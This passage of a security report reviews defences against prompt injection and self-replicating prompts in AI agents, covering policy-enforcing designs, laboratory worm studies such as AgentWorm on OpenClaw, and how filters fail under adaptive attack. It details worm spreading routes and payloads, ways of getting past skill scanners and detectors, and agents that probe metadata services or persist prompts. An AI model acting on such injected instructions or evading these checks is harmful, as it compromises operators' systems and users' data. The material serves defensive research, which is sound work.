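| Multi-CaMeL | Off | GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 | AssetOpsBench | About 14 points fewer |

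The FIDES figures are averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks. Costa and colleagues instead emphasise that FIDES's completion rate is 8 points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same policies, which reduce the ordinary agent's rate to 42%. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the lead grows to 16 points. The CaMeL figure comes from Nikolaou and colleagues, who compared CaMeL with their own checker. Peters-Gill and colleagues used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, which consists of multi-step jobs in managing industrial equipment. Syed and colleagues warn against direct comparisons between defences that work at different layers, and here the models and tasks differ too.

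Much of the loss comes from planning. Sometimes a tool's result shows that the plan needs another step, but by then CaMeL's privileged model can't add one. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, 22 of the 97 plans didn't do what the user wanted, which a better model might correct. Another 17 tasks failed because both CaMeL's policies and the checker blocked them, although there was no attack.

The kind of work also affects how many tasks an agent can complete. CaMeL completed 28 of 40 office tasks, which involve mail, calendars and files, but only 6 of 21 Slack tasks. Costa and colleagues had classified the same benchmark and found that 5% of the office tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks require an agent to read the data before it can choose its actions. An agent with fixed duties, like the example company's, should therefore lose less capability than an assistant that has to improvise. Some tasks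 that require reading first ought to fail, such as those that tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions inside.

CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters in the tests described in *ToolFence* (2026). Each task may require the system to write a program, interpret it, rewrite it after errors and call the quarantined model several times.

### What no proof covers

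A proof that a system enforces its policies doesn't show that people wrote the right policies. Suppose the example company lists a supplier as a permitted reader of contract data because the two exchange drafts. An employee then asks the mail agent to complete the supplier's form with whatever details it requests. If the form requests contract prices, the agent can send them, because the plan includes completing the form and the policy lets the supplier read contract data. CaMeL and FIDES would both have enforced the policy as written. According to Willison, the CaMeL paper lists the need to specify and maintain policies among the system's limitations. He finds such rules hard to reason about even after two decades in application security.

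False content in a permitted field can also do harm. A supplier's email can give the wrong delivery date, or an invoice can give the attacker's bank account, without any instruction to the model. Costa and colleagues note that an email could also make the quarantined model return an empty summary. The company can require that some values, such as bank accounts, come from its own supplier records, but it can't do that for a delivery date that only the supplier knows.

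Most of these designs rely on a person to decide cases that the rules don't settle. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue among the weaknesses of human oversight, and Meta mentions users who blindly confirm warnings. Willison points out that even experts make mistakes, as when the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. An employee who has approved forty genuine messages to suppliers in a day is unlikely to read the next one closely.

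## Laboratory tests of worms that spread from agent to agent

CaMeL, FIDES and RTW-A all change the software that runs an agent. Without changing it, an operator can still give the agent written security rules, restrict its commands or confine its tools to a sandbox. Researchers have tested these simpler measures against working self-replicating prompts, with uneven results. Against the AgentWorm attack, a sandbox stopped the spread completely, command restrictions barely reduced it, and the best written rules cut successful attacks by less than half. In a later study, a one-paragraph warning stopped nearly all spread.

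### Morris II and Prompt Infection

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented the Morris II worm in 2024 and published a revised version in 2025. It targets email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve relevant ones when drafting replies. When an assistant retrieves an email containing the malicious prompt, the model follows it and copies the prompt into the outgoing message, which the recipient's assistant then stores too. In Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's Prompt Infection, also from 2024, connected models pass a malicious prompt to each other in direct messages, so the attack needs no mail store.

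Both attacks spread from agent to agent in the laboratory, but under favourable conditions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) note that a store like the one in Morris II keeps incoming text word for word, so the software does part of the copying. *AgentWorm* adds that Morris II ran on simplified mail assistants and that an infection ended once an assistant stopped retrieving the malicious message.

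### AgentWorm's attack on OpenClaw

AgentWorm's experiments used an unmodified March 2026 release of OpenClaw. The researchers ran several agents on one machine, each with its own files and settings, and linked them through software that imitated a group chat. They infected the first agent themselves and then left the agents to talk.

The worm's target is the file of operating rules that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. In an infected agent, this file contains instructions to run the payload, which is whatever the worm does besides spreading, and a standing rule to pass the whole text on in shared channels. The text can reach a new agent by three routes:

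- **Web page:** the infected agent shares a link, and the new agent fetches the instructions from the page.
- **Skill:** the infected agent recommends an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and the add-on's setup steps change the rules file.
- **Direct message:** the infected agent sends the text in the chat and asks the new agent to adopt it.

The researchers combined each route with three payloads. One collected information about the machine, one wasted its computing power, and one fetched further commands from the attacker's website. They ran 50 trials of each combination on each of five language models, for a total of 2,250. A trial succeeded only if the worm's text was in the new agent's rules file, the payload ran after a restart, and the agent's reply to an ordinary message in a new channel contained the worm. The worm had up to three attempts per trial, each lasting up to eight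 turns of conversation.

| Language model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes | All routes, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |
| Average | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 46% |

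GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super resisted most attacks sent by link or message but accepted malicious skills almost as often as the most compliant model did. A skill's setup steps normally change an agent's configuration, so a malicious change probably looks less suspicious there than in a chat message from a stranger.

In some of *AgentWorm*'s tests, success depended heavily on the payload. By direct message, the information-gathering payload succeeded against GLM-5 in 62% of trials and the remote-command payload in 16%. By web page, MiniMax-M2.5 ran the remote-command payload in 90% of trials and the resource-wasting one in 42%. *AgentWorm* concludes that the payload made no difference, but it bases this on the average rates for the three payloads (69%, 62% and 57%), which hide these differences. A company that tests its agents with one payload could badly misjudge the risk from another.

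Retries raised the average success rate from 46% to 63%. The extra chances alone may explain most of this increase. *AgentWorm* attributes it to persistent persuasion that wears down a model's defences, but later attempts should then succeed more often than the first. Instead, for all five models, retries raised the success rate by less than independent attempts would have. Blocking repeated requests from the same agent would help, although a 46% success rate on the first attempt would still sustain an outbreak at *AgentWorm*'s assumed contact and cleaning rates.

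### How long infections lasted and how far they spread

In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times. The worm was still in the rules file after every restart, and the payload ran after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops, where a hop is one transmission to a new agent. Chains that spread through skills averaged 4.8 hops, compared with 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. Each model rewrites the text of a direct message, and in these chains the instructions became vaguer and sounded less authoritative with each copy, whereas a web page or skill stays the same however many agents use it. The chains used MiniMax-M2.5, the most susceptible of the five models, so other models would probably produce shorter chains.

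A version of the skill attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program with similar features. It succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans skills for dangerous commands, so the researchers rewrote their skill to get past the scan. Hermes also loads the full text of a skill only when a conversation calls for it, so the payload didn't always run.

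### Written rules against AgentWorm

The researchers tested three sets of written rules based on advice that OpenClaw users publish for each other. They left out Nemotron-3-Super. Without added rules, the attack success rate averaged 65% across the other four models.

The mildest rules, which require the agent to be careful with outside content and to ask when in doubt, reduced the attack success rate to 55%. A stricter set also requires the agent to treat text from web pages, emails and other users as data and never as instructions, and the rate with it was 53%. The strictest set forbids the agent to change its own files at the request of a message, web page or skill, and 37% of attacks still succeeded against it.

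The paper reports only 180 trials, or 60 for each set of rules, so the true rate under the strictest set could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 49%. The rates for each route are even less certain because each comes from 20 trials. Attacks by skill succeeded in 65% of trials with the mildest rules and 75% with the stricter ones. *AgentWorm* offers a reason why stricter rules might not help on this route, but the increase amounts to only two more successful attacks, which chance could easily produce.

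The researchers found a common pattern in the failures of the strictest rules. The model read the security rules and the worm in the same file and gave both the same authority. It then followed the worm, whose numbered steps were easier to act on.

### Command restrictions and the sandbox

OpenClaw has built-in controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. An operator can disable the shell or limit it to a few commands that only read files. The researchers treated these two settings as one condition because both block the commands in all three payloads. They also tested OpenClaw's sandbox, which runs every tool in a Docker container and discards the container's files when the session ends.

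| Stage | No added control | Command restrictions | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm is in the rules file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Payload runs | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passes the worm on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Under command restrictions, the overall success rate is zero only because an attack must run its payload to count as successful. The worm still spread because OpenClaw agents write files and send messages through separate tools, which shell restrictions don't affect. With only five trials per model in each cell, the drop from 76% to 70% is too small to show that the restrictions slowed the spread.

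*AgentWorm* calls agents that spread the worm without running its payload asymptomatic carriers. They are hard to notice because nothing harmful happens on their machines. They also appeared in the main experiment, which had no added controls. Kimi-K2.5 often refused to run the payload's commands after a restart, but it still passed the worm on in 55% of trials, while only 40% met all three conditions. Across the five models, the worm spread in 73% of trials. *AgentWorm*'s projection for 40,000 agents uses the lower figure of 63%, so it leaves these carriers out.

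Even the zero success rate for payloads may depend on how the researchers wrote them. *AgentWorm* describes the remote-command payload in one place as fetching its orders without the shell, but elsewhere lists a shell command among the reasons the restrictions blocked it. A version that used only the agent's web tool would presumably still run.

The sandbox worked because AgentWorm has to change the rules file to spread, and that change never left the container. The small number of trials matters less here because the sandbox discards the change whichever model made it. But the tests checked for the worm in a new channel, so they don't show what happens if an agent forwards a prompt before its session ends.

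Discarding every write would make an agent that relies on memory less useful. Each night, the example company's mail agent would lose its notes file and any documents it had saved only in the container. *AgentWorm* does not report how much legitimate work its sandboxed agents could do. The company could instead make the rules file read-only and store notes in a separate file that the harness doesn't load automatically. This would block the edit to the rules file that AgentWorm relies on, but the notes could still act as a persistent carrier.

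### Worms across three agent frameworks

AgentWorm's sandbox result doesn't generalise to every self-replicating prompt, because the worm in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* still spread by message when its agent couldn't write files.

Zha and Wang tested their worm on three frameworks, which they don't name because the maintainers are still working on fixes. They first wrote a program that searches a framework's source code for persistent carriers, and it found 31. The frameworks load 26 of these into the user's part of the prompt and five into the system instructions. One of the 26 is a list of pending tasks that the harness loads each time it wakes the agent. Models obeyed malicious text more often when it appeared in the user's part, perhaps because they treat that part as a direct request. Zha and Wang describe compliance only as "high" or "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown.

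The worm completed three-hop chains within each framework and one across frameworks, with no human involvement after the first message. In another test, an infected agent with few permissions wrote to another that could use a shell, and the second agent carried out the attacker's commands. Matsuoka described this danger for agents that can only draft text.

Zha and Wang report 100% compliance for both language models they compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't say how many trials they ran. Both models are small, and their developers have since replaced them. The experiments show that such a worm can work across different frameworks, but they give little indication of how often it would succeed against a current model.

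### Prompts that spread by persuasion

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied prompts that spread because one agent convinces another to adopt a goal or belief. They produced these prompts by artificial evolution. A language model rewrote a pool of candidates, and the researchers measured how well each one spread and used the best ones as the basis for the next round.

In one setting, six coding agents shared a project, and the researchers infected one of them, which could only send messages. The prompts promoted either harmless causes, such as whale conservation, or harmful ones, such as AI dominance over humans. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if the memory file it left behind clearly advocated the cause. The AI-dominance prompt spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.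 When the infected agent could reach only one teammate, the prompt usually spread no further.

Infected agents rarely did serious damage. With Gemini 3 Flash and the AI-dominance prompt, agents probed the cloud metadata service in one of 20 trials. More often, they added startup commands to make the prompt persist or wrote programs to copy it into other files. Network rules that block access to the metadata service would still be useful, though they can't stop the messages.

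In the other setting, a chain, agents met in pairs, talked for up to ten turns each and then lost their conversation history, so a prompt could survive only in an agent's files. The researchers evolved prompts for four actions: writing an advertisement to a file, secretly marking a user's code, deleting personal files and running an installation script from an unknown source. Prompts for all four spread with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A prompt designed to steal secrets never spread with Haiku.

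These trials also provide some evidence on whether separating notes from automatically loaded files helps. Agents that had saved the prompt in their standing instructions file infected the next agent in 55% of attempts. Agents that had saved it elsewhere did so in 17%, and usually failed because they didn't raise the subject. The agents chose where to save the prompt, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the difference suggests that protecting the instruction file would slow this kind of spread considerably but not end it.

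Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every prompt. Even when the researchers put one in its instruction file, it removed the text and warned its partner. But more capable models were not always safer, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Agents with coding tasks spread prompts less, often because they focused on the task and failed to pass the prompt on. Agents were also more suspicious when the researchers presented the conversation as part of a social network.

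Adding a single paragraph of warning to the clean agent's instructions had the largest effect. The paragraph described mind viruses as patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. It stopped nearly all transmission, even when the researchers tried to evolve new prompts against it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the prompt from its own instructions.

Papadopoulos and colleagues consider such prompts a real but currently limited threat. On a private imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, they evolved prompts but found none that spread by posts alone. They had moderate success only with a hybrid, in which an installation script itself overwrote the agent's instruction file. A sandbox or a ban on unknown scripts could stop that version, because it relies on running code as well as persuasion.

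### Assistants connected only by shared files

The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* can't message each other, so limits on agent-to-agent messaging wouldn't help. Its main tests used 36 simulated workplaces and households, each with three to 12 assistants running on OpenClaw. The researchers placed one poisoned file in each workplace or household and ran every simulation twice with each language model.

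| Language model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Assistants that could also pass it on | Runs that reached a second hop | Runs that reached a fourth hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 93% | 76% |

The last two columns understate how far some chains could travel, because many were still active, or had run out of clean assistants, when the simulation ended. After correcting for this statistically, the researchers estimate that 85% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro chains would reach a seventh hop. GPT-5.6 Luna's chains tended to die out on their own, with about 29% stopping at each hop.

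An egress allowlist would do more against this attack than against most self-replicating prompts, because infected assistants rely on the attacker's online service to restore the prompt's wording. OpenClaw allows such connections by default. If an allowlist blocked the service, the assistants would have to reproduce the prompt from memory, and it would lose detail at each hop. The attack could still spread, but less reliably. An allowlist would also stop the theft of documents, which 96% to 100% of infected assistants sent to the service.

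The researchers also tried checking new memories before an assistant saves them. They used a ready-made classifier to detect instructions that seemed to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also four of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. The example company could use such a check to select which lines in the mail agent's notes file need an employee's approval.

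Finding a prompt that worked took much more effort for some models than for others. An AI agent, supervised by the researchers, repeatedly revised the attack's wording and tested it. This search took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, about 20% of runs reached a second hop. Luna had looked about as resistant at a comparable stage, so the researchers don't treat the Grok result as evidence of immunity.

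### Self-replicating prompts found by GPT-Red

OpenAI also uses automated search to find attacks. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), it trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models while those models learned to defend themselves. The exercises imitate web browsing, email, calendars and code editing. OpenAI used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it used for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text.

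On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found self-replicating prompt injections (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that some copies travelled several hops through Slack messages. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls.

The finding suggests that an attacker may not need to design the replication by hand, because a search that rewards successful injections can discover it, at least with resources like OpenAI's. OpenAI plans to train future models against self-reproduction. Cross also cites outside commentators who recommend limiting which agents can write and what outgoing tools can do. These limits would help even if the training missed a new version of the attack.

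### Comparing the experiments

| Study | Setting | How the prompt travels | Main result | Defence with the clearest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentWorm* | OpenClaw agents in an imitation group chat | Web pages, skills or messages, then the agent's rules file | 63% of trials succeeded | Sandbox: no spread |
| *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* | Three unnamed agent frameworks | Messages and persistent files | Three-hop chains, including one between frameworks | Minimal permissions or RTW-A: no spread |
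| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Coding teams and chains of paired agents | Persuasion by message, then the agent's files | 55% of attempts succeeded when the prompt was in the sender's instruction file | Written warning: almost no spread |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Personal assistants whose users share files | Memory and files, with help from an outside service | 38% to 98% of assistants adopted the goal | Memory classifier: flagged all infected memories from the main attack |
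| OpenAI's GPT-Red, as reported by Cross | Simulated agent tasks | Emails and files | Agents copied the injection | Training against self-reproduction, which OpenAI plans |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. *AgentWorm* counts an attack as successful only if the payload runs, which lowers its figure, but it also allows three attempts, which raises it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the percentage of assistants infected also depends on how often people exchanged files. The results in all five rows come from controlled settings.

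### Why a written warning worked better in one study

Papadopoulos and colleagues stopped nearly all spread with one paragraph of text, while the strictest rules tested in *AgentWorm* still let through 37% of attacks. The length or detail of the text can't explain this difference, since the *AgentWorm* rules named the files the worm tried to change.

One likely reason is how well each warning matched the attack. The evolved prompts openly asked agents to preserve a text and share it with others, which the warning told them to distrust. AgentWorm's messages looked like routine setup instructions. A model had to recognise that a request to update its configuration came from an untrusted source before it could apply the strictest rules.

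The position of the malicious text also differed. In the chain experiments, a warned agent's instructions were clean, and the malicious prompt arrived in a message from another sender. Many of AgentWorm's successes came after the worm had entered the same file as the security rules, where the model could not reliably distinguish the operator's text from the worm's. Position can't fully explain the difference, because direct messages also start outside the file and still succeeded in 35% of trials under the strictest rules.

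The choice of models may matter just as much. Most of the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which *AgentWorm* tested. Running both attacks against both warnings on the same models could separate these explanations, but neither study did this.

The example company could add a warning to the mail agent's instructions with almost no effort, but relying on it would be risky because a determined attacker can keep searching for wording that gets past it. The warning withstood the evolved prompts, but Papadopoulos and colleagues describe their evolutionary method as basic and say they did not try to optimise it. GPT-5.6 Luna also seemed resistant for hundreds of test jobs before a longer search found an attack that spread.

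## Tests of prompt filters and trained resistance

Security companies and researchers have also built defences specifically against prompt injection. Some scan or label the text that reaches a model, and others train the model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. Several stop about 98% of the attacks in a fixed test set but do much worse against attackers who can study the defence first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

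### How the defences work

A pattern scanner checks text against a list of rules, which might describe a dangerous shell command or the format of a credit card number. It runs quickly, and an administrator can see which rule caused an alarm, but it detects only text that matches an existing rule.

Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are trained classifiers. Their developers adapted BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, by training it further on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The classifier scores each new text, and the filter blocks text that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

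A language model can also act as a judge. In *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu describe a system from their company, Preamble, in which the operator writes rules in ordinary language and a model checks text against them. This is more flexible than a fixed list, but the attacker's text may influence the judge. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari demonstrated a related weakness in using a model to rate the importance of an agent's memories. GPT-4o gave their malicious prompt an average of 1.9 out of 10, but the average rose to 10 after they added text aimed at the rater.

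Data Sentinel and MELON test how suspicious text affects a model. Data Sentinel gives a detector model the text along with a trivial task, such as repeating a secret word. If the model fails the task, it probably followed an instruction in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent produces the same tool call in both runs, something in the data probably caused it, because the user's request was present in only one run.

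Spotlighting marks text with special symbols to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model follows that request. An attacker who knows the special symbols may be able to imitate them, so Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, choose them at random from a long list for every request.

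Developers can also train the model itself to resist injection attacks. Syed and colleagues describe instruction hierarchies, which train a model to give more weight to instructions from trusted sources, so the developer's instructions should outweigh a command in a web page. The related methods StruQ and MetaSecAlign train models on examples of injection attacks. However, the model only learns a preference and may not follow it every time.

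### Results on fixed sets of attacks

Wang and colleagues tested random separators against 1,200 attacks drawn from 12 published methods. The agent's only task was to summarise text. Attacks succeeded 1.83% of the time with GPT-3.5, 1.92% with GPT-4, 4.28% with DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17% with Llama 3. The defence added only 0.06 milliseconds per request. The researchers claim it stops more than 98% of attacks across models, but only the two GPT results support that figure.

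They also calculate how often an attacker who has the whole list of separators should succeed:

$$P = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar{p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of separators, and $\bar{p}$ is the average chance that an attack works when the attacker guesses the wrong one. With 100 separators and $\bar{p} = 5\%$, $P$ is 5.95%. A longer list makes a correct guess less likely, but it can't bring $P$ below 5%. The protection therefore depends mostly on $\bar{p}$, which Wang and colleagues measured with attacks written in advance. An attacker who finds wording that works without a correct guess can raise $\bar{p}$, and the formula doesn't limit how high it can go.

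A low success rate can also mean that the test attacks were weak. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a GPT-4 agent followed the injected instruction about a quarter of the time. A defence that reduced this rate to 2% would have stopped about 23 of every 100 attacks, because about 75 would have failed without the defence.

Filters can also perform differently when they see more context. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guard models, which are language models trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. Adding retrieved documents to a request changed the verdict in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the guard model. On average, 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable model when it checked requests but the least stable when it checked answers. The tests covered harmful content in general,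 not prompt injection, but they suggest that the example company should test a filter on whole contexts, including the contract and the notes file, as well as on single emails.

### Tests in which the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that a fixed test set says little about security. Real attackers can learn how a defence works and change their approach, so a fair test must let them do so. The study used four kinds of attacker:

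- a method that uses the model's internal calculations to find effective wording
- a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attacks
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts
- more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they expected to work best. Ten of the defences address prompt injection. RPO and Circuit Breakers address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

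| Defence | Type | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeated user request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
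| Data Sentinel | Trivial task for a detector model | 100% |
| MELON | Second run of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Human participants in the competition beat all 40 challenges. In a subset of scenarios that both groups attempted, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69%, while the participants between them succeeded in all.

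These percentages are the share of scenarios in which the attacker eventually found text that worked, with many attempts allowed. They don't mean that 95 of every 100 malicious emails would get past Spotlighting. The reinforcement learning method, for instance, ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each scenario. The attackers also saw how the system responded, and the evolutionary search received each detector's confidence score. A stranger emailing the example company's mail agent would normally see much less. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take.

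An attacker can recreate some of these conditions, though. If the company uses a filter that anyone can download or rent, the attacker can test emails on a private copy until one passes and then send only that one, so the company would receive a single email and the filter would raise no alarm.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues reported similar results in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences and got past all of them, with attacks consistently succeeding more than 50% of the time.

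Training may hold up better if it keeps generating new attacks against the current version of the model. In earlier research on image recognition, training on a fixed collection of attacks failed against new ones. Models became meaningfully more robust only when new attacks were generated throughout training, and only against the types of attack generated. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red follows this approach. *The Attacker Moves Second* did not test a defence of this kind.

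### Virtual Donkey and copied text

A self-replicating prompt has to copy itself, which gives a filter something more specific to look for. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, who built Morris II, also designed a filter against it called Virtual Donkey. It compares each reply an assistant drafts with the documents the assistant retrieved. If the two overlap too much, it flags the reply as possibly containing a copied prompt.

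*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) examined DonkeyRail, the public version of this filter. DonkeyRail combines three standard measures of textual similarity into a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when the score reaches 0.5. On its developers' stored test data, it caught all 1,495 malicious replies and wrongly flagged 29 of 1,500 harmless ones. But the code that generated the data labelled a reply as malicious if it contained a particular phrase, so these figures mainly measure how well the filter recognises copies that keep the original wording.

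Xiao defined spreading differently. In his test, three email agents passed messages along a chain, and the injected text asked for a harmless calculation. A reply counted as spreading only if the next two agents both did the calculation with new numbers. He prepared 72 versions of the text in advance, without consulting the filter's scores. With the model GPT-6 Luna, 19 of the 72 spread, and DonkeyRail missed eight of those. Because the sample is small, the share that the filter catches could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 77%. Rewording and reformatting were enough to get the eight versions past the filter, although no attacker had tried to evade it.

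The filter also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. It never flagged an ordinary acknowledgement, but it flagged every reply that correctly quoted a document or reused a template at the user's request. Such tasks made up half of the test, probably a larger share than in most offices. Blocking the flagged replies would have reduced the number of tasks completed by the stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, from 188 to 93.

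Xiao raised the threshold to a level that produced no false alarms on a separate group of 192 legitimate replies. On the test replies, the higher threshold still caused 15 false alarms and caught only one of the 19 replies that spread.

Filtering is difficult partly because the filter lacks information. Whether the mail agent may copy a supplier's paragraph depends on what the user asked for and what the company allows, and neither affects DonkeyRail's score. Xiao shows that two conversations can contain identical text but require opposite decisions because different policies apply, so any filter that reads only the text must get one of them wrong. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by giving the policy to the software that makes the decision.

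### LLM tagging and the Hermes skill scanner

Lee and Tiwari's defence, LLM tagging, adds the sender's name to the start of each message between agents. The receiving model can then distinguish these messages from the user's.

Tagging by itself reduced attack success by only 5%. Lee and Tiwari explain that a model may obey an injected instruction even when it knows where the text came from. Combinations worked much better:

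| Other defence | Attack success when combined with tagging |
|---|---|
| Marking agents' text with a special symbol | 0% |
| An instruction never to change the user's request | 3% |
| Repeating the user's instructions | 16% |

Marking alone stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after Lee and Tiwari adapted their prompt to it. They tested tagging only with handwritten prompts and warn that automated methods might get past it. Their experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are both now old.

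The skill scanner in Hermes Agent checks each new skill against more than 65 pattern-matching rules at installation. According to *AgentWorm*, it blocked all three original payloads in every attempt but flagged none of the three reworded versions. The scanner never detected the instruction to pass the worm on, which contained only ordinary language and no commands.

The scanner explains little of the attack's lower success rate on Hermes, because that rate covers only skills that had already passed the scan. The scanner mainly forced the researchers to rewrite their payloads. An attacker who reused the published versions would have failed.

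### Resistance in newer models

Xiao's test also measured how well two recent models resist without a filter. GPT-6.1 Sol did not follow the injected instruction in any of its 216 outputs, whereas GPT-6 Luna spread it in 26% of cases. Sol was allowed some reasoning before it answered and Luna was allowed none, which may account for part of the gap. Zero failures in 72 independent chains would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%, and Xiao's versions provide less evidence than 72 different attacks would because they all expressed the same instruction.

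Other recent models also do well against fixed attacks, as GPT-5.5 did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, but in *Share-Borne AI Virus* a long search found a prompt that spread with GPT-5.6 Luna. Nasr and colleagues broke defences running on models from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates can't be applied directly to current models. The newer results show that an attacker now has to search for longer, but not yet that the search will fail.

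A developer's reported attack success rate for its own model is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the testers allowed and whether they could adapt between attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees how the defender responded and tries again. The success rate on the first attempt alone was between 0% and 1%. That rate does not measure how often later attempts succeed, which the benchmark was built to test.

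### What a 1% error rate means in practice

Suppose a filter misses 1% of attacks, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. The probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs about 69 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once and 459 for a 99% chance. Sending 459 emails costs almost nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts because the chance of success rises with each one.

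The same filter is too weak to keep an attacker out, but it might still stop the attack from spreading. At the contact and cleaning rates assumed in *AgentWorm*, a filter would have to stop just under 99% of copies to end an outbreak.

This holds only if each copy has an independent chance of being caught, which usually isn't the case. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time. Once an attacker finds wording that passes at one agent, identical copies will pass at every agent that uses the same filter, and the attack will spread as if there were no filter. The 1% is then the share of wordings that get through, not the share of copies. Using different filters on different agents would help, as long as the same wording didn't get past them all. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

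False alarms are a separate problem, because malicious messages are rare. Suppose one item in 100,000 is malicious, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless items:

$$99{,}999 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}000$$

Even if the filter catches the one real attack, the company gets about 1,000 false alarms. If its agents read 2,000 items a day, an employee would have to check about 20 false alarms a day and would see a real attack every 50 days. After weeks of false alarms, that employee might well dismiss the real one. To get down to ten false alarms per real attack, the filter would have to flag no more than one harmless item in 10,000. DonkeyRail flagged nearly 2% of harmless replies even on its developers' data.

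### Why defenders still use filters

Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited—component of a broader defense strategy", because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. Many attackers will copy a published prompt without changing it, and a filter trained on published prompts will catch most of those. A skilled attacker has to spend time and money on testing before getting past the filter.

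Filters also produce alerts, which other controls can use. If the example company suspends a sender after three alarms in a day, an attacker who hasn't practised elsewhere gets only a few attempts. If the filter misses 1% of attacks, the chance of getting through is about 3% in three attempts, compared with 63% in 100 attempts. An honest supplier who sends ten emails a day would almost never trigger the rule.

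Attackers can also use alerts against the company. Xiao points out that an attacker can plant text to trigger a defence and make the agent refuse legitimate work. An attacker who controls a supplier's account could get that supplier suspended, or overwhelm the employee who reviews alarms.

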